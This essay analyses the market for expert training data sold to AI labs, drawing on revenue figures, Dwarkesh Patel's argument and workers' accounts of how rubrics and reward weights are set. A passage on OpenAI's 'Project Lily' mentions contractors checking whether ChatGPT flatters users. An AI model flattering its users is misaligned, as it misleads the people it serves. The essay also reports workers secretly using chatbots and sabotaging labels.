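Most of the figures for Mercor's competitors come from Contrary Research. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) is the source for Surge's 2025 revenue, and that figure is less certain.

| Company | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 |
| Scale AI | About $870 million | 2024 |
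| Turing | About $300 million | Annualized, around early 2025 |
| Invisible Technologies | $134 million | 2024 |
| micro1 | Over $100 million | Annualized, December 2025 |

There is no comparable published figure for Handshake, which entered the business in 2025, but it has about 800 experts on full-time contracts, according to Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a Chinese report on the data trade. If each worked 40 hours a week, they would work 32,000 hours a week in total, about a sixth of the estimate for Mercor.

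Mercor's growth overstates the growth of the whole market. If Moreau's figure is right, Surge grew by only about 17% in 2025. Some of Mercor's new business came from Scale, which lost OpenAI and Google as customers after their competitor Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. That business moved from one vendor to another without increasing demand for experts.

Chinese developers also buy from American vendors, but estimates of how much they spend differ. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with US data companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, two entrepreneurs in the industry gave Forbes this number, based on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The number is therefore secondhand and came through sellers.

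Other evidence suggests a smaller market. Z Finance puts the Chinese budget for advanced training data at 1 to 2 billion yuan (at most about $300 million). A summary of Lambert (2026), *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, reports that Chinese labs prefer to build their own reinforcement learning data, but Lambert did not visit Tencent or ByteDance, the two companies behind the Forbes estimate. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, rarely buys data, while ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba bought more in 2026. Chinese labs provided only about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, although Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more of them.

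### A small share of a developer's revenue

By 2025, each of the leading AI labs was spending roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation, according to *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025). That is a large sum for paid human judgment but a small share of a leading developer's revenue. Fortune reported in November 2026, from a securities filing, that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and $1 billion would be about 1.5% of it.

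The two figures are a year apart, and spending on data has probably risen. But Mercor's sales in October 2026 were running at $3 billion a year, and even if Anthropic had bought everything, the cost would have been only about 4% of Anthropic's revenue.

A company with that much revenue can afford to buy data that helps only a little, so high spending doesn't show that it depends on expert labor. If $1 billion of expert work increases annual profit by $1.1 billion, the purchase makes sense even if the developer could manage without it. Low spending wouldn't show that experts are dispensable either, because something cheap can still be essential. A gasoline car won't start without spark plugs, though they are a tiny part of its price.

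### Why revenue is a poor measure of expert labor

The reported revenue doesn't show how much developers spend on rubrics. According to Contrary Research, Mercor sells AI labs the work of experts who rank a model's answers, write answers for models to imitate, write rubrics, test models, and help build simulated workplaces in which AI agents practice. The revenue combines all of this work, so the total would look the same whether rubrics had replaced preference learning or developers were buying more comparisons.

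Rising revenue also doesn't mean that each task needs as much expert work as before. Suppose a rubric costs $1,000 in expert time, and a developer buys 10,000 of them for $10 million. Models then draft most of the criteria, and the cost falls to $300 per rubric. At that price, the developer covers more occupations and buys 50,000 rubrics for $15 million. Spending has risen by half, while the expert labor in each rubric has fallen by 70%. To distinguish this from growing dependence, we would need the number of tasks and the hours per task over several years, and the reports on Mercor's finances include neither.

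Vendors can also sell the same dataset to several labs, which raises their revenue without adding expert hours. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at Mercor, told 硅星人Pro that some datasets are exclusive to one lab while others go to several.

In the worst cases, very little of the money recorded as spending on specialist data reaches an expert. Z Finance describes an order from a leading Chinese developer for 100,000 legal, medical and programming questions with answers, at 50 yuan (about $7) each, or 5 million yuan in total. The main contractor passed the work to a regional company for 30 yuan per item. That company divided it among campus agents for 12 to 15 yuan, and the students who did the work got 1.5 to 3 yuan, or 3% to 6% of the original price. The buyer could check only 3% to 5% of the items, so the suppliers prepared the first 5% carefully and used scripts to fill in much of the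 rest.

Some companies buy data without believing they need it. One person in charge of buying data for leading developers told Z Finance that large companies had approved huge budgets for computing and data at the start of the year. Advanced chips were hard to get, but the money for data was already available, and buying more data was unlikely to make the results worse.

Many of the figures and forecasts come from companies that profit from high demand for expert data. Mercor, for instance, estimates that the leading labs have obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they need. The estimate may be sincere, but Mercor would benefit if investors believed it.

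### The argument from spending to the limits of models

In a December 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel treats the spending as evidence about the models themselves. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in training them in advance to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Developers keep paying for such training, so Patel infers that they expect models to remain poor at learning on the job. In his view, that would mean AI with the full range of human abilities is not close.

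A later essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, extends the argument to rubrics. Patel writes that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts to produce examples, write rubrics and explain their reasoning, and that this is why the data industry earns billions of dollars a year. Patel estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Bigger models wouldn't close the gap, because under published formulas relating a model's performance to its size and data, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data to perform as well.

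In the first essay, Patel considers the reply that developers need this training only to build an AI researcher, which will then discover a better way to learn. Patel answers that an AI researcher wouldn't need to know how to make a consultant's slides, yet developers pay to teach that too. A second reply is that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but argues that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company.

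The second reply is stronger than this answer makes it seem. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on expert data and people use the resulting model in ten billion sessions. The data costs ten cents per session, so a developer might well buy it even if the model could learn the same things on the job. In the later essay, Patel agrees that training can be "ludicrously inefficient" and still pay off, because its cost is spread over so many uses. Developers could therefore be making these purchases whether or not they expect models to learn like people soon.

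One reader, commenting on the first essay, suggests that the right comparison may be between a person and a large group of AI agents. The group could notice that it lacks a skill, build a training environment for it, and update its models. It might need 1,000 times as much data as a person but still learn faster, because thousands of copies would be collecting the data. The reader says this would not work for some skills, such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

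Another hope is that training on enough varied tasks will produce a general ability to handle new ones. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes this as the labs' main bet and calls the outcome an open empirical question. If the bet succeeds, buying expert data now could reduce the need to buy more later.

Rubrics complicate Patel's argument because they can either teach a skill or specify a standard. A bright new lawyer still has to learn from a partner how much risk a client will accept and how long a memo should be. A model that learned as quickly as a person would also need someone to tell it what counts as good work where opinions differ. Paying for that information isn't a sign of poor learning, though paying hundreds of experts for it to cover a single skill might be. Even then, some of the experts may be covering different cases or representing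 different opinions. Purchases of worked examples are better evidence for Patel's view, but the revenue figures combine them with rubrics.

### Buyers' tests of purchased data

Developers can use an ablation test to measure whether purchased data helps. They train one model with a supplier's data and another without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. Z Finance reports that large Chinese developers now run such tests on one supplier after another and permanently drop those whose data brings no improvement. According to 硅星人Pro, they have also begun to calculate the return on their spending.

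These tests would be much better evidence of dependence than revenue, but the companies keep the results private. The tests can also be unreliable. Z Finance says that buyers often judge a dataset by looking through it or training a very small model on it, and that one developer may find a batch useful while another finds it worthless.

EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) describes a result published by Mercor, which trained a large Qwen model on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the share the model completed on the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. If each training task took 10 to 20 hours, as in ProfBench, experts paid $85 an hour would have earned between $1.6 million and $3.3 million in total. That seems a reasonable price for the improvement, but the result doesn't show whether tasks written by a model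 would have worked as well.

In part of the market, models have already replaced experts, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge. Jinyan Su, a researcher who works on this stage of training, writes that apart from a few leading companies, the many small vendors sell almost entirely synthetic data, which a person has at most looked over quickly. Z Finance, which cites this view, adds that some vendors collect long chains of reasoning from leading models and resell them after light editing. Ablation tests can identify data that doesn't work, but not who wrote it. If model-written data passes these tests, the buyer didn't need experts to write it.

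Buyers also get more use out of the expert work they do pay for. A developer that buys 100,000 items may vary their form to produce 300,000, according to 硅星人Pro. It then has little reason to buy similar material from the same vendor, so the vendor has to offer something new, such as another branch of law. Reusing items this way reduces the expert labor behind each training example, but developers still need experts in new subjects.

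### AI and simulated workplaces at the vendors

The vendors also use AI heavily. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models (inference) as on employee salaries. But those salaries apparently don't include pay for the contractors who write rubrics and grade answers. Foody says the models make Mercor's team better at its work, but does not claim that they have replaced experts. Handshake has 800 full-time experts, which also suggests that vendors still see a need for people.

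Buying training environments could do more to reduce expert labor. An environment is a simulated workplace, with copies of programs such as email and a calendar, where an AI agent can attempt the same task many times. If the result is easy to check, the reward can be verifiable. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Dina (2026) notes in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor's chief executive had invested in the startup.

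Environments replace some kinds of human judgment better than others. A program can confirm that the amounts in an expense system match the invoices. It can also confirm that an agent sent an email, but the agent may have written to the wrong person or forgotten an attachment. It is harder still to check whether a travel plan suits both the boss and the person the boss is meeting. 硅星人Pro reports that vendors have experts break such requirements into rubrics, some with 40 or 50 criteria and a few with more than 100. Like a rubric, an environment removes the need for people to grade each attempt, but experts may still have to define success.

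Building the environments also takes work, though much of it is programming rather than professional judgment. Patel says that copying common applications is very labor-intensive now, but expects progress once models can write accurate copies themselves. That would make environments much cheaper, but it would not supply an expert's view of what makes a good travel plan or legal memo. Mercor says human experts remain irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law.

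Developers can sometimes do without a particular vendor. Palazzolo, writing in The Information, calls data-labeling companies important but "not absolutely crucial", since their customers have cut spending from time to time. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. But Meta owns almost half of Scale, so it could get expert work elsewhere, and the suspension is only weak evidence that developers can do without experts.

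Mercor's forecasts suggest that expert pay will take a smaller share of its revenue. The company expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. Direct costs, which are mostly contractors' pay, would then take 44 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2030, down from 67 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor could achieve this by selling the same datasets repeatedly, using more AI, or charging more for the same hours. It also expects foundation model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue in 2030. If contractors' pay remains the same share of direct costs, contractors will still earn more in total as long as revenue grows by more than about half.

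## Workers' accounts of who decides what a good answer is

Mercor and its competitors sell the judgment of lawyers, physicians and screenwriters, but these professionals follow other people's instructions. Papers on the public datasets describe how people wrote and reviewed the rubrics. Commercial projects are confidential, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from workers who talked to reporters.

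Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 of these workers for *You Could Be Next*, an investigation in The Verge and New York Magazine. Most asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Their jobs are narrow. Some write rubrics, some grade those rubrics, and some use them to grade a chatbot's answers. Others write an ideal answer or explain step by step how they arrived at it. No worker sees a rubric from the developer's order through to the reward, so tracing that process requires combining several accounts, including some from related work such as rating conversations.

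### The developer's order

In Dzieza's example of a typical order, a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists. They complete enough tasks for a first batch, then the work stops while the developer tests how the data affects its model. The developer may then ask for slightly different data, limit the work to organic chemists, switch to another vendor or end the project.

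The developer therefore decides which subjects get rubrics and who counts as an expert in them. Some developers also want rubrics only for prompts their models can't handle, so a worker has to find a request that makes the model fail before writing criteria for it. Training gains nothing from prompts the model already handles, but this requirement keeps experts from choosing prompts solely by what they consider most important in their job.

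Rubric writers can lose their work as models improve. One of Dzieza's interviewees, who has a master's degree in linguistics, had written rubrics steadily for a year. By late 2025, the models could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to at most one. The project ended, and he had been without work for five months.

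Developers also settle conflicts between experts and users. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, the economist Tyler Cowen brings up studies in which readers prefer AI-written poems that people with literary taste consider worse. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, answers that Mercor generally aims for what the heaviest users of AI products would want, which sometimes differs from the view of the top 1% of poetry experts. Foody says that researchers and product leaders at the AI labs largely decide how to balance the two, with Mercor as their partner. A poet can write a rubric that penalizes crowd-pleasing verse, but the developer can reject the rubric or hire a different poet.

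Vendors can advise a developer but can't overrule it. A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that developers withhold information from vendors too. But developers sometimes don't know exactly what data they need, and the vendor's staff and experts may then have more influence on the standard than their formal position suggests.

### The guidelines

The next step is to turn the order into instructions for the workers. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay for WIRED, the television writer Fowler (2026) describes working on 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months. The first task was to grade conversations with a chatbot on a scale from 1 to 5. A "bible" set out how the chatbot should respond, and workers had to justify every grade in writing. Managers praised the workers' creative skills but asked them to copy the justifications word for word from the scoring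 guidelines.

Copying the guidelines into the justifications makes the grades more uniform, but it also hides disagreement. A grader who thinks a guideline is wrong has no place to say so, and people who read the justifications see the guidelines presented as the expert's own reasons.

Guidelines can also change during a project. For the Guardian report *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*, Bansal (2025) interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates the output of Google's AI products. One said that the guidelines changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently. Under a document from April 2025, an answer that repeated hate speech or sexually explicit material was no longer a safety violation if the user had supplied the material. Raters had to apply this rule even if they disagreed with it. Google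 says its policy on hate speech has not changed.

Instructions can require workers to handle prompts even when they say they lack the expertise. Bansal cites a TechCrunch report that Google stopped letting contractors skip prompts outside their expertise, including medical ones. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Another of Bansal's interviewees, a professional writer, had to enter details on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google says the ratings help measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models. If so, these accounts describe testing rather than rewards in training.

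### The expert's draft

The person who drafts a rubric has the most freedom to choose what it contains. Katya, a former journalist who had moved into marketing, told Dzieza about a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote prompts, an ideal response to each, and a detailed checklist that defined that response. Each task took several hours, and she enjoyed the work. A later project was almost identical, except that her prompts also had to make the model fail, and she had the same time to write them for lower pay.

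Time pressure can reduce the human contribution. A retail specialist had to invent prompts that models couldn't answer. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots for help, then asked another to make the result sound more human.

The vendors forbid workers from using AI to complete tasks, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how common this is. Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. One reported seeing colleagues use AI "all the time" and lose their jobs for it. Mercor says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Some criteria that developers buy as human judgment may still reflect the preferences of an existing chatbot.

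A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. This sabotage is easier in preference learning than in rubric writing, because a single deliberately bad choice looks like an honest difference of opinion, while a reviewer can read an absurd criterion and remove it.

### The reviewer's changes

Reviewers can send drafts back, and workers can lose their jobs over low grades. On a video-annotation project that Fowler joined, reviewers graded each annotator's work from 1 to 5. Most people scored around 2, and managers threatened to remove those who consistently scored lower. Typical corrections replaced "red" with "maroon" or "grunt" with "grunting". The reviewers weren't necessarily more qualified than the people they graded. Managers recruited them from the annotators with the best scores, which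 favors people who already follow the current guidelines closely. They sent at least one reviewer back to annotating.

At GlobalLogic, a second rater graded the same items, and the two met if their ratings differed. One worker told Bansal that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the rating. The sociologist Antonio Casilli comments in the same article that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation can sway such decisions. Agreement recorded after such a meeting is weak evidence that the raters actually agreed. PRBench's independent votes on each criterion are more informative because the voters did not have to reach a joint decision.

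These meetings also remove disagreement, which Foody considers useful. In Conversations with Tyler, he says that Mercor wants some disagreement among its poets because too much consensus would miss the unusual cases. He also says that Mercor often has AI models assess the rubrics people write, partly to catch experts who are tired or not trying hard, although he doesn't claim that the models have the final say.

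Some reviewers also look for forbidden AI use. Under an internal document that Cox obtained, they must not tell workers why they suspect it, since that would make it easier to hide. This probably helps catch cheats, but it also prevents an honest expert from answering the evidence. The document also bars AI-detection tools as unreliable, so reviewers decide from their impression of the overall pattern.

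### The weights and the judge

After delivery, the developer decides how to turn a rubric into a reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Gunjal and colleagues then chose the numbers for explicit scoring by hand. Missing one essential criterion costs exactly as much as missing one important and one optional criterion:

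1.0 = 0.7 + 0.3

Suppose that answer A misses only an essential criterion, while answer B misses only an important one and an optional one. The researchers could have chosen other numbers that keep the three labels in the same order:

| Essential | Important | Optional | Points A loses | Points B loses | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Tie |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | B |
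| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | A |

Only the first row shows the weights used in the study. Even if an expert had assigned every label, the person who chose the weights would have decided which answer training favored.

A weight of 1.0 is also probably less than a clinician means by calling a dose "essential." In the bicarbonate rubric, recommending about 150 mEq is essential, but two "important" criteria are enough to outweigh it. The other six criteria have a combined weight of 4.3, so the dose would need a weight above 4.3 to guarantee that any answer recommending it beats any answer that doesn't.

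Experts have more control in some projects. In PRBench, for instance, the experts who wrote the criteria also set their weights. But a training team can later change how much each criterion counts. ARL-RR discards the weighting between groups of criteria, and RAR² drops many of the criteria that a judge scores inconsistently. In implicit scoring, Gunjal and colleagues left the weighting to the judge, so neither an expert nor a researcher chose how much an essential criterion counted in a particular answer.

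The AI judge's scoring also determines what a vague criterion means in practice, and the developer can correct or replace the judge. Under the conditions workers describe, the person who wrote the rubric doesn't learn how the judge applied it, so they can't object.

### What workers know about the project

Katya's managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and did not tell her what the project was for, which Dzieza says is standard practice. Projects have codenames, and workers who find out who the client is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. Some are so afraid of breaking these rules that they invent codenames for the codenames when they discuss work online.

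Confidentiality protects a developer's plans from competitors, but it makes rubrics harder to write well. A nurse asking about chest pain needs a different answer from a frightened patient. An expert who doesn't know which product the rubric is for has to guess who will read the answer or rely on the guidelines, and either way the developer gets less of the judgment it is paying for.

Monitoring may have a similar effect, because working out what a rubric omits can take a lot of thought and little typing. Mercor's workers install Insightful, a program that records their computer activity. Chris, a television producer, told Dzieza that it tracked his time to the second and, if he didn't type for a few minutes, asked whether he was working. He could lose pay for time the software classed as unproductive. He began turning it off while he read instructions, and worked unpaid when a task took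 too long. Companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating.

Projects often end without warning. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor told the workers it had been canceled. Fowler expected 20 hours a week for two months on a first contract and got about 10 hours a week for two weeks. Workers on Surge's data-labeling platform often learn that they have lost the job only when they find no tasks on their dashboard.

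Mercor told Dzieza that this kind of contract work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. That describes the contracts fairly, but it also means workers risk their income if they annoy a manager. Chris saw people disappear from a project the day after they mentioned exceeding the target time. Neither Dzieza nor Fowler describes anyone who lost a job for disputing a criterion, but people with so little security have good reason to keep such objections to themselves.

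### Favorable accounts and the choice of interviewees

Some workers had better experiences. Dzieza spoke to a playwright who made $10,000 a month, and people who joined Mercor early told him it paid well and gave them human supervisors they could ask for help. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* features Khaleda Khan, who spent six months at xAI tracing how its chatbot Grok arrived at its answers and correcting invented facts. She found many of her journalistic skills useful there, and the job paid better than journalism.

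Another journalist in that article, Bettina Blass, had the influence that Katya lacked. For a year and a half, she worked with a German startup, tisix.io, on a tool that turns press releases and police alerts into news articles. She wrote the tool's rules using standards from her own profession, such as putting the most important information first. She also knew the client, the product and its purpose. Her case suggests that teaching a model what good writing is does not require the secrecy and narrow tasks found elsewhere. However, the project was much smaller, and she usually earned more as a journalist.

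Most of these accounts don't explain how the reporters found their interviewees, but AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* gives the number of people its researchers approached.

| Account | People | How the reporters found them |
|---|---|---|
| Dzieza | More than 30 workers | Not explained |
| Bansal | 10 current and former GlobalLogic workers | Not explained |
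| Cox | 4 contractors | Not explained, but the article invites workers to get in touch |
| Fowler | The author and various colleagues | Through the author's own contracts |
| Reuters Institute | 4 freelance journalists | Not explained |
| AlgorithmWatch | Over 50, interviewed in depth | Contacted over 200 workers on four continents |

Thirty people are about 0.1% of the 30,000 who work through Mercor in a week, and unhappy workers may be more willing to talk. Dzieza and Fowler may also have drawn on some of the same teams, since both describe the same large project, which Mercor ended and restarted at lower pay, and both quote a nearly identical Slack message comparing workers to hungry fish. The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist at several companies, but they can't establish how common the practices are. Contracts and internal documents also provide evidence of the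 secrecy and the ban on AI use.

### Whether anyone can contest the criteria

Foody considers human judgment the scarce resource, and the subtitle of the Conversations with Tyler episode calls "knowing what good looks like" the scarcest. He argues that in areas such as law, the right approach often exists only in experts' heads, so models can't learn it from published text. He expects models to quickly automate perhaps 50% to 75% of what experts do, but to need human expertise for the rest for a very long time. He thinks that within five years most high-end knowledge workers could be training models.

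A developer can depend on experts even if they have little authority. It may need a poet's knowledge, pay well for it, and still decide which poems its model should write. It has some good reasons to keep that power. Experts disagree, a specialist may prefer answers that ordinary users can't follow, and the developer is responsible for the product.

Critics object to the workers' weak position. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that confidentiality keeps workers from using their experience to demand better terms. The economist Daron Acemoglu suggests union-like organizations that would own data collectively, so that companies can't play workers off against each other. Workers filed three class-action suits against Mercor in the six months before the article appeared, arguing that it controls them too closely to treat them as independent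 contractors. If they win, they would gain legal protections but not necessarily a say in the rubrics.

Another worry is that the standard depends on who gets hired. Cowen tells Foody that he doesn't trust contemporary poets and is uneasy about giving them so much leeway. Foody answers that models will eventually learn the tastes of every era and match them to each user. That would make the choice of poets less important, but somebody would still have to select the people who represent each taste.

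Defenders of rubrics, including Gunjal and colleagues, can reply that written criteria can at least be inspected. This argument is strong when the rubrics are published. OpenAI released the physicians' criteria for HealthBench, so Mahmoud and colleagues could calculate that 76.1% of the benchmark's weight rewards answers for including something. A reward model's score would not have revealed that imbalance so directly.

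But most commercial rubrics are probably private, and nobody has published a total, so the comparison rests on estimates. At ProfBench's pace, writing as many rubrics as the seven public datasets contain would take only 2% to 4% of the hours that Mercor's contractors may have worked in the first half of 2026. If they spent a larger share of those hours on rubrics, Mercor alone produced more in six months than all seven datasets contain. Katya's tasks took several hours each, so the share needed may be even lower.

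Public rubrics are also a poor sample of the ones developers buy. Gunjal and colleagues released about 40,000 model-written rubrics for medicine and science, nearly five times the number of tasks in the seven human-written sets. Most of the tasks in Mercor's map of the US economy are not covered by public benchmarks of any kind.

Outsiders depend on leaks for the rest. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reports from internal documents that people read real ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models. Contractors on the project check, among other things, whether ChatGPT flatters users or presents itself as too human. Many users would probably support both standards, but they had no chance to read the instructions or object to them.

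When criteria are written down, a developer's staff can find a bad one and delete it, which they can't do with a single parameter of a reward model. For experts and users, transparency depends on whether the criteria are published. A physician who thinks a HealthBench criterion is wrong can quote it and explain why, but a physician who wrote a confidential rubric for Mercor can't show it even to a colleague.
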